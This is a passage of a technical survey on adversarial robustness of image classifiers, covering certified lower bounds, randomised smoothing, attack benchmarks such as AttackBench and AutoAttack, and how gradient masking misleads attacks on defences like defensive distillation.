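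lowest margin within r ≥ a · x + b − r D(a)

where D is the dual norm. The ranges l and u for each layer come from the same calculation on the layers before it. They depend on r, and so do a and b, so finding the largest provable radius takes several runs.

At radius 0.8 in the example, x lies between −0.7 and 0.9. The upper line is 0.5625(x + 0.7) for the first unit and 0.3125(0.9 − x) for the second. Substituting both into the margin gives 0.244 + 0.0625x, which is lowest at x = −0.7, where it equals 0.2. This is also the true lowest margin at this radius. The relaxation gives the exact lowest margin at every other radius too, so it proves a lower bound of 0.9, the true distance.

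This is not typical. It happens because the example margin is a concave function of one input. Such a function is lowest at an end of the range, and the upper lines are exact at both ends.

With a second input, the relaxation can prove less than the true distance even if the margin is still concave. Take the margin 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with the input at the origin and distances in l-infinity. The true distance is 0.5. Within radius r, the relaxation's upper lines add up to x₁ + 2r, which can reach 3r, so it proves only 0.333. At the corner (r, r), the second unit outputs 0 while its line gives r. Intervals prove only 0.25. The greatest slope happens to give exactly 0.5, so relaxation is not always the best of the three methods.

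A unit that raises the margin causes a different kind of loss. The margin 0.6 − x + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below 0.1, so no adversarial example exists. Starting from x = 0, Fast-Lin proves robustness only up to 0.625, because its lower line is negative to the left of 0.5. CROWN, a 2018 successor by several of the same researchers, can give the lower line any slope from 0 to 1. Its standard rule picks 1 if u is farther from zero than l, and 0 otherwise. Here it picks 0 and proves robustness only up to 0.6. With a slope of 0.5, the relaxed margin is 0.1 everywhere, which proves robustness at every radius. This is why alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the slopes instead of fixing them in advance.

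On small networks, Weng and colleagues found that the exact minima from Reluplex were two to three times as large as their bounds, which took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. Even if an attack had found the exact minimum, someone who knew only the bound could not rule out that the attack's distance was 100% to 200% too large. On larger networks, their bounds were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, a much slower way to relax the same problem. Their method computed bounds for networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core.

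The table compares the methods on the example network, including the single-region lemma, whose bound is the distance from the input to the edge of its linear region. For each bound, the last column gives the maximum percentage by which the attack's result of 1.1 could exceed the exact distance. The actual excess is 22%.

| Method | Lower bound | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear region | 0.1 | 1,000% |
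| Product of the layers' stretching factors | 0.348 | 216% |
| Greatest slope | 0.55 | 100% |
| Intervals | 0.567 | 94% |
| Linear relaxation | 0.9 | 22% |

### The distance along the gradient

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, whose work on smooth boundaries came up in connection with the alignment condition, take a different route to a lower bound. From the input x, they follow a straight line in the direction of steepest descent of the margin and measure the distance t to the first boundary point on it. This takes one gradient and a one-dimensional search. The true distance d cannot exceed t. Their theorem limits the error in the other direction: for any angle a between 0 and 45 degrees there is a width σ such that

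d ≤ t ≤ 2 cos(a) × d for every input less than σ from the boundary

Within that band, t / (2 cos a) is therefore a lower bound on the true distance.

The proof requires that the gradients at x and at the closest boundary point p differ in direction by less than a, and that, within distance d of p, the boundary depart from its tangent plane at p by no more than cos(2a) × d. The line from x must then have crossed the boundary by the time it is cos(2a) × d beyond the plane. That point is (1 + cos 2a) × d from x measured at right angles to the plane, and at most (1 + cos 2a) × d / cos a = 2 cos(a) × d measured along the slanted line.

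If the gradients have to agree closely, the boundary may be quite curved, but the factor is close to 2. The factor approaches √2 if the gradients may differ by almost 45 degrees, but the boundary then has to be almost flat. The proved lower bound is therefore never more than 71% of t, even for a linear classifier, where t is the exact distance.

The theorem assumes a smooth boundary of limited extent, as the result on unique closest points did. The width σ depends on m, the smallest length of the gradient near the boundary, and H, the largest second derivative. It is at least the smaller of

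m(1 − cos a) / (2H) and 2m cos(2a) / H

These are equal when a is about 43 degrees, which gives a factor of 1.461 and a width of at least 0.135 m / H. For a linear classifier, H is zero, so the band has no limit.

On the earlier ellipse, with margin 1 − x₁²/4 − (x₂ − 0.2)², m is about 1 and H is 2, so the band is only 0.065 wide. From the input (1, 0), t is 0.697, and dividing by 1.461 gives 0.477. This is below the true distance of 0.632, but the input is almost ten times too far from the boundary for these formulas to guarantee a lower bound.

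The inequality can fail farther out. If the input of the one-input network moves from 0.1 to 0.01, the gradient still points right, so t is 1.19, while the true distance to −0.8 is 0.81. Dividing t by √2 gives 0.841, which is more than the true distance and so not a lower bound. Rounding off the kinks to satisfy the smoothness assumption would barely change these numbers.

Using the theorem therefore requires knowing that the input is near the boundary. A successful perturbation smaller than σ would show this, but σ depends on m and H, which are not readily available for an ordinary deep network. A robust input has no such perturbation, so the guarantee covers only the inputs that are easiest to attack.

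Brau, Rossolini and colleagues tested the estimate on networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They had no exact distances, so they used the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks had found as the reference. For each network, they took a random 60% of the test images and estimated the width empirically as the smallest distance at which t exceeded 1.461 times this reference value.

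| Network | Empirical width | Mean reference distance | Mean t |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs | 0.58 | 1.20 | 1.67 |

Only 11% to 16% of the images they analysed were within these widths. They then ran four attacks with a budget of t / 1.461. No attack succeeded on an image within the width for MNIST or the traffic signs. A few attacks succeeded on the other two networks, so the supposed lower bound was wrong for the images they fooled. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the widths were measured on a sample of images, not proved, and they acknowledge that such measurements give only an upper bound on the real width.

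### Networks whose margin bounds or equals the distance

The slope bound is weak on ordinary networks because nothing in their training keeps the slope low. A designer can build a network from layers that never stretch a vector, so that K is at most 1. A single run of such a 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound on the distance, equal to the margin divided by √2. For the image on which the ResNet-56's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of 0.07, Brau, Piras and colleagues obtain a proved radius of about 0.24 from a 1-Lipschitz network.

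The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Some designers add a training penalty that brings the weights close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee exact orthogonality. Others compute the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ for any square matrix θ. A third group updates the weights only within the set of orthogonal matrices.

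In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the last approach for networks with up to two billion parameters. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it simply shifts the image, perhaps also flipping its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and use orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau, Piras and colleagues know of no transformer with proved radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

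Useful bounds require large margins as well as a limit on the slope. A 1-Lipschitz network can have tiny margins, so training has to enlarge them. One common loss is zero only when the correct class leads by at least √2 ε, the margin required to prove that no adversarial example lies within radius ε.

With two classes and a single margin function, the √2 disappears and the margin is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. It equals the true distance near the boundary if the gradient has length 1 there. Following the gradient downhill then lowers the margin by 1 per unit of distance, so the distance to the boundary is at most the margin, and by the Lipschitz bound it is also at least the margin.

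The function 1 − |x − 0.2| has this property everywhere except at 0.2, and it has the same boundary points as the example network, −0.8 and 1.2. At x = 0.1 its value is 0.9, the true distance, and it decreases to the left, so a gradient search from there finds the global minimum. The same search on the original network ends at 1.2, even though the two networks classify every input identically. The misleading gradient therefore comes from the margin function rather than the boundary.

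In principle, the 1-Lipschitz constraint doesn't rule out any two-class boundary, since the signed distance to any boundary is 1-Lipschitz. But in practice it reduces accuracy. *LipNeXt*'s best ImageNet network classifies only 57% of images correctly, and accuracy falls further as the proved radii grow.

Errors in software can also invalidate the bounds. The power method, the usual algorithm for computing a matrix's largest stretching factor, approaches that factor from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the proved radius too large. Brau, Piras and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues formally checked the program behind GloRo, a method for training such networks. In one demonstration, the program declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that radius.

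The same mathematics can be used to detect adversarial inputs. If a perturbation of size ε has changed an input's class, the altered input lies within ε of an input in another class, so its margin is at most √2 K ε. Rejecting every input with a margin no larger than this therefore catches all such perturbations. On a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues certified the detection of every successful attack within the radius. For a standard VGG-16 network, they replaced K with a local estimate. The detectors rejected all the successful attacks, and the estimate was large enough to certify between 62% and 82% of them. At ε = 0.5, one of their detectors also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, or 32.2% after the network was adversarially trained.

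### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier but proves robustness for a different one. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of the input and returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

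(s / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz bound. Whatever the base classifier, smoothing limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/s for every class.

In the one-input network, the base classifier keeps the original class between −0.8 and 1.2. With s = 0.5, 95% of the noisy copies of 0.1 fall in this range. The runner-up class gets the remaining 5%, and the proved radius is 0.82. With s = 1, the share in the range drops to 68% and the radius to 0.47, and the boundary of the smoothed classifier moves from −0.8 to about −0.73. With s = 2, the smoothed classifier never returns the original class, because no input has more than 38% of its noisy copies in the range.

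A smoothed radius is not a lower bound for the base classifier. If the base network also misclassifies inputs between 0.2 and 0.201, the true distance from 0.1 to the nearest misclassified input is only 0.1. With s = 0.5, fewer than one in a thousand noisy copies land in that interval, so the smoothed radius is still 0.82. Comparing this radius with the distance that an attack finds on the base network would therefore be a mistake.

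The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the result holds only with a stated confidence. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same class, this confidence level supports a p_A of only 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2 times s. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to only 3.8 times s. Each copy also takes a lot of computation. In the paper's ImageNet setup, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters removes the noise from each copy before a classifier with 305 million parameters labels it.

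Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security depends on an absolute guarantee. They also point out that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer. For many other uses, a known and adjustable error rate is acceptable, and smoothing has the advantage of not constraining the network's design.

The base classifier has to be accurate on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for a 2020 method that uses uniform noise to prove l1 radii on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, the method certified 69.8% of images for a network trained on noisy images and 10.2% for one with standard training, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

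### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that have a proved radius of at least ε. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack limited to ε. The share of truly robust images lies between the two. Attacked accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share classified correctly without any attack, so for a single network the gap between attacked and certified accuracy is at most clean accuracy minus certified accuracy.

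Hu and colleagues report certified and clean accuracy but no attack results. The table gives their best results in the Euclidean norm. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was trained with extra images from a diffusion model. The two ImageNet networks have two billion parameters each and were trained separately for each radius.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest possible gap |
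|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 24.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9 points |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8 points |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6 points |

At the smallest radius on CIFAR-10, between 81.7% and 92.7% of images are robust, which leaves an uncertainty of 11 points. At 108/255 the range is wide, and only an attack could lower the upper bound. On ImageNet at radius 1, the certified share is much higher than the 14.2% certified by an earlier Lipschitz network, but more than three-quarters of images still have no certificate.

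The gap between attacked and certified accuracy looks much larger when the two figures come from different networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues put the best attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. They don't give the norm or radius, but records of this kind normally refer to l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. At that radius, *CTBENCH* reports a certified accuracy of 34.9% and a clean accuracy of 49.8% for a network trained with a method called TAPS. Loose proofs can account for at most 15 of the 39 points between 74% and 34.9%, because the TAPS network classifies only 49.8% of images correctly even without an attack. The other 24 or more points reflect a difference between the networks. Training for provable robustness gives up accuracy that adversarial training keeps, and nobody has proved how much of the 74% would remain under a better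 attack.

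## Comparing attacks with one another on large models

The exact distance to the closest misclassified input is unavailable for large image classifiers, and proved lower bounds are usually far below the smallest perturbations that attacks find. Researchers therefore run several attacks on the same images and record the smallest perturbation found for each image. These perturbations form the attack frontier. Each one is an upper bound on the true distance, so comparing an attack with the frontier can show that the attack is poor, but it cannot show that the best attack has found the global minimum.

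In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) divided known attacks into components and recombined them into a pool of 576 attacks, 568 of which were new.

### The optimality index

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) scores each attack by comparing two robustness-perturbation curves, which plot accuracy against permitted perturbation size. One curve uses the attack's own distances and the other uses the frontier's. The frontier's curve is never above the attack's.

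Let S be the share of images that the model classifies correctly without any attack, and let ε₀ be the size at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. Then

index = (S ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (S ε₀ − area under the frontier's curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. (The formula in *AttackBench* has the accuracy at ε₀ in place of S, but the accompanying text makes clear that it means accuracy without an attack.)

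Take three inputs, all classified correctly, and two attacks.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The frontier's curve reaches zero at 0.6. The area under each curve up to 0.6 is the average distance, with any distance above 0.6 counted as 0.6. This gives 0.433 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.367 for the frontier. A's index is (0.6 − 0.433) / (0.6 − 0.367) = 71%, and B's is (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.367) = 86%. Running both attacks and keeping the better result scores 100%, because the pool contains only these two attacks.

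A's poor result on input 3 does not lower its index, because distances beyond ε₀ all count the same. The farthest image also sets the scale for all the others. If we add a fourth input on which both attacks find a distance of 6, A's index rises to 98% and B's to 99%, although A's perturbation for input 2 is still 67% larger than B's. So an index of 98% does not mean that perturbations are about 2% too large.

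*AttackBench* calls the index for one model "local optimality" and its average over several models "global optimality". These terms do not refer to local and global minima. An attack could have a global optimality of 100% and still stop at a poor local minimum on every image, if no other attack in the pool found a closer adversarial example.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the frontier's curve as the best-known lower bound on robustness, which can cause a similar confusion. The frontier's curve is the lowest that attacks have produced, but the model's true curve may be lower still, so the frontier's curve is an upper bound in the terms used for distances.

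### AttackBench's design and rankings

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original authors. Cinà and colleagues ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. One model for each dataset had no defence.

Every attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the model. A wrapper around the model counts the queries and saves the smallest successful perturbation, because many implementations return the last point they reached instead of the best. After 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, which stops the search without any change to the attack's code.

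Attacks designed for a fixed radius need an extra search to find the smallest radius at which they succeed. AttackBench runs each of these attacks at ten radii. It doubles the radius after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then bisects between the two. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries.

The table gives the two highest average indices for each norm.

| Norm | CIFAR-10: first | CIFAR-10: second | ImageNet: first | ImageNet: second |
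|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| l2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | Targeted APGD, 98.1% |
| l-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

APGD scores well even though its designers intended it for a fixed radius. Most of the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its length does not determine the step size, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so each one missed closer adversarial examples that other attacks in the pool found.

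An attack's average score can hide an almost total failure on one model. In the Euclidean norm, FAB scored 97% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network but only about 1% on a network whose defence obscures its gradients. One version of APGD scored 97% and 96% on the same two networks.

### Different programs for the same attack

These scores depend on the implementation, and two implementations of the same attack can score very differently. On CIFAR-10 with the l1 norm, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. By default, ART's version restarts five times at each radius, while the original runs once. The restarts used up the query budget before the search could try smaller radii.

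On ImageNet, the original version of APGD scored only 36.2% in l2 and 39.1% in l-infinity, compared with 95.9% and 97.0% for the version in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used a cross-entropy loss, whereas AdvLib's default loss is based on differences between class scores. They also found implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack that waste queries by computing two gradients separately where one would do.

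Some low scores reflect software failures. The Brendel-Bethge attack scored 31% in l2 on CIFAR-10, but the tested version found adversarial examples of any size for only 38% of images. On the undefended network it succeeded on 5.4% of images, barely more than the 5.2% that the network misclassifies without an attack. The attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class, so even if it reached a poor local minimum, it would still return an adversarial example, though the perturbation could be too large. Its ranking is therefore not evidence about the quality of the minima it finds.

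The published index for this attack on the undefended network is 26.5%, which is also hard to reconcile with the formula, since an attack that finds almost no adversarial examples should score close to zero. The lowest scores are therefore less trustworthy than the top rankings.

### AutoAttack

Most papers that propose a defence test it with a fixed pool called AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled it from four attacks, all run at one chosen radius:

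- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, in one untargeted run.
- APGD on a margin divided by a gap between scores, much like the loss in ALMA, with one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, also with one run for each of those nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Each gradient-based run has 100 iterations. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) explains that the standard version of AutoAttack runs the four attacks in turn and passes on only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The number of queries therefore depends on the model. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack in the Euclidean norm, it used an average of 195 queries per image on a model that it broke completely and 7,566 on one where it failed on 77.1% of images.

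Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

The pool matters because each component fails badly on some models. On its worst model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best component did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted APGD.

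Croce and Hein also compared nine targeted runs with an untargeted attack restarted five times. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs reduced model accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons for APGD with the score-based loss. One model's accuracy was 49.0% under the untargeted attack and 37.3% under the targeted one. Nine runs use more computation than five, but the result also fits the earlier point that the highest-scoring wrong class need not have the nearest boundary. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually did better.

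Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test but say it is not the ultimate attack. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it remains the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. AutoAttack looks for a misclassified input within one fixed radius of an image, so it does not estimate the image's distance to the decision boundary.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

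In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built pools of attacks that estimate the whole curve within a fixed number of queries. They used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They used 17 of the models to choose the attacks and tested the resulting pools on the other 13.

The full pool contains seven attacks, though not every attack supports every norm. Each can run from its usual start, from five random starts where the attack allows restarts, and towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. A run can use up to 1,000 queries. The best way to divide a limited budget among so many runs is too expensive to find exactly, so Scionis and colleagues use a greedy algorithm:

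1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its budget to any higher multiple of 100.
3. Calculate how much each change would raise the average index on the 17 models, and divide by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest result, and repeat until the total budget is spent or no change helps.

The algorithm never takes queries away from a run, so it may miss a better combination. However, this also means that the ensembles for 8,000 and 12,000 queries contain the one for 4,000, so a user can extend a small test without starting again.

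The table compares the results with AutoAttack's on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns give the number of models on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, measured by index and by accuracy at AutoAttack's usual radius.

| Norm | AutoAttack, mean index | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | At least as good by index | At least as good at the usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
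| l1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 |
| l2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 |
| l-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 |

AutoAttack has no l0 version in this comparison. The l0 ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models.

The improvement is clearest in l2, where even the 4,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 models by index. The methods perform almost equally in l-infinity, the norm researchers have studied most, with AutoAttack stronger at its own radius by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

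The index for AutoAttack is approximate, because Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve flattens towards zero, the straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Some differences in l-infinity are below 0.1 points, small enough for this error to matter.

The compute an attack needs also depends on whether robustness is measured at one radius or many. AutoAttack averaged 192 to 7,006 queries per image across the held-out models, but those queries test only one radius, whereas one ensemble run gives the whole curve.

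### What the query budgets suggest about local minima

The greedy algorithm spent most of its largest budget on restarts and targeted runs.

| Norm | Share of 4,000 queries | Share of 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 60% | 85% |
| l1 | 38% | 78% |
| l2 | 43% | 73% |
| l-infinity | 45% | 73% |

In every norm, at least 7,000 of the 8,000 queries added between the smallest and largest budgets went to new starts or new targets. Many local minima would produce this pattern, because once a run has settled near one boundary point, more steps from the same start improve the result little, while another start may lead to a closer point.

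The 1,000-query limit explains part of the pattern, because the algorithm could not extend runs that had reached it. However, the algorithm gave the basic PDPGD run in l1 only 600 queries and its restarts 2,100. It could have extended the basic run, but it gained more per query from new starts. Restarts can also help an attack that has not converged, so direct evidence of separate minima would require comparing the boundary points that the runs reached. Scionis and colleagues do not report this comparison.

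The split of queries between targeted runs and restarts varied by norm. In l2, targeted runs received 4,700 queries and restarts received 4,000. In l-infinity, targeted runs received only 100 and restarts received 8,700, even though AutoAttack relies heavily on targeting in that norm.

The best single attack can also be unnecessary in an ensemble. DDN led the l2 ranking in AttackBench, but the l2 ensembles gave it no queries. An attack improves an ensemble only if it finds closer points on images where the other members do badly.

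### Ranking the defences

Scionis and colleagues then used the 12,000-query ensembles to rank the 30 models. For each image, they took the largest distance that the ensemble found for any model in the group. These distances form the "defence frontier". A model's defence index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

Suppose the ensemble finds distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for one model, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for another. The defence frontier is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The first model's index is 1.1 / 1.3 = 85%, and the second's is 1.0 / 1.3 = 77%.

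This avoids choosing a radius, which can strongly affect a ranking. When Scionis and colleagues varied AutoAttack's l2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet in l-infinity, all ten models moved by at least two places.

A model's robustness ranking can depend on the norm. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against l-infinity attacks, ranked first in l-infinity but 13th in l0, 14th in l1 and 16th in l2. A model trained against l1 attacks ranked first in l1 and third in both l0 and l2, but 16th in l-infinity. On ImageNet, three models from one research group ranked in the top four in every norm.

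To save queries, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. Further queries can only lower the new model's curve, so it would also rank lower under the 12,000-query ensemble. This does not prove that the established model is more robust, because a better attack could lower the established model's curve too. A proof would require a lower bound on its robustness.

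The defence index has the same weakness. If the attacks stop at poor local minima more often on one model than on others, that model's distances are too large and its rank is too high. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fairly evaluate defences that obscure gradients.

### Minima that every attack misses

An index of 99% means that an attack's results are close to the best in the pool. In the example with three inputs, A scored 71% and B 86%. Suppose a new attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.1 for input 2, where the frontier was 0.3. A's index falls to 56% and B's to 67%, although neither attack has changed. No one could have known from the earlier scores that the closer point existed.

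Testing on held-out models does not remove this problem, because the frontier for those models comes from the same pool of attacks. If all the attacks miss a part of the boundary, they can miss it on the held-out models too. The test does show that the choice of attacks carries over to other models, since the average index on the 13 held-out models was within 0.4 points of the average on the 17 used to choose the ensembles.

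At AutoAttack's usual radius, both pools of attacks missed adversarial examples. On one ImageNet model in l2, 20.3% of the 1,000 images survived AutoAttack and 15.5% survived the 12,000-query ensemble, so all four of AutoAttack's components missed an adversarial example within the radius for at least 48 images. On another ImageNet model in l-infinity, 32.2% survived AutoAttack and 33.1% survived the ensemble, so the ensemble failed on at least nine images for which AutoAttack found an adversarial example.

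Choosing different target classes can also reveal such misses, since nine targets leave out most of the classes in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) orders the target classes by a rule based on linear classifiers instead of by the model's confidence. Its attack succeeded more often than AutoAttack on several defended models for both datasets, and ran five times faster on ImageNet.

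Comparing attacks with one another shows that an attack missed a closer adversarial example only if another attack found one. An exact solver showed that the best distances found by the pool of attacks were still 4.1% above the true minimum for the small MNIST networks in UG100. The corresponding figure is unknown for the 30 models that Scionis and colleagues tested.

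## Models on which gradient search fails

A gradient search can miss the closest adversarial example in two ways. It can converge to a local minimum and return a valid adversarial example that is farther away than necessary. It can also receive no useful gradient, in which case it often returns nothing and the model looks robust. Both failures can occur in the one-input example network, whose margin is 1.2 − ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(−x − 0.2). A search from 0.1 stops at 1.2, although −0.8 is closer. A search from −0.1 never moves because the slope there is zero, although −0.8 is only 0.7 away.

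Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that exist. Removing it does not guarantee that a search will find the closest adversarial example. In the 2017 comparison with Reluplex, gradient descent had usable gradients but still moved away from the true minimum.

### Vanishing, shattered and randomised gradients

Gradients vanish where the function that the attack follows is flat. ReLUs cause the flat stretch between −0.2 and 0 in the example network, and softmax is another common cause. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 5 higher than the wrong class, so the wrong class has probability 0.0067. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't move the decision boundary, but it reduces the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer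 stores zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero too.

Gradients can vanish even in models with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. A ResNet-20 was so confident on all 1,000 test bubbles that its gradient at the first step rounded to exactly zero. A linear classifier never gave a zero gradient on the same kind of image. Burfitt and colleagues found that networks trained well past their best test loss gave many zero gradients at points far from the decision boundary.

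A model has shattered gradients when it contains an operation with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each input up to the next multiple of 0.1 before passing it to the example network. The margin becomes a step function with a slope of zero at almost every input, but the distance from 0.1 to the closest misclassified input is still 0.9.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a remedy called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which includes the rounding when computing the margin but ignores it when computing the gradient. At 0.1 this gives a slope of −1, so the search moves right until it passes 1.1, where the rounded input is 1.2 and the margin is zero. The search therefore finds a boundary point at distance 1.0 but still misses the closer one at 0.9.

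Randomised gradients come from models that make random choices each time they run. Suppose the slope at some input is −5 or +3 with equal probability. The average is −1, so the search should move right, but any single evaluation has a 50% chance of sending it left. The average of 100 evaluations has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

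A randomised model has no single decision boundary, because it can classify the same input differently each time. For some of these models, Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the perturbed input ten times out of ten.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early defence that relied on masking, though its designers did not intend this. It trains a first network with all logits divided by a temperature T, typically up to 100, before the softmax. It then trains a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels, and deploys the second network with T = 1. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it stopped both the fast gradient sign method and the attack used in its original tests.

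Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the second network compensates for the division during training by making its logits about T times larger. At T = 100, the sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Once the division is removed, the softmax saturates and its gradients vanish, as in the example with a margin of 500.

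The original attack could also use gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it then failed because it gave equal weight to every class, including those whose scores were far too low to matter. Larger logits made this error worse.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes. On MNIST, the original attack had succeeded on 0.45% of images. The modified attack reached its chosen target class on 96.4%, changing an average of 36 pixels. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels, so the distilled network was no harder to attack. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. In a separate paper the same year, Carlini and Wagner reported three attacks, including the penalty method described earlier, that succeeded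 on every image with or without distillation.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out defences with proofs of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table gives results for the defences whose accuracy they report both before and after these attacks.

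| Defence | Source of masking | Remedy | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | pixels become strings of 0s and 1s | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | same | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | compression, random pixel removal, patching | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
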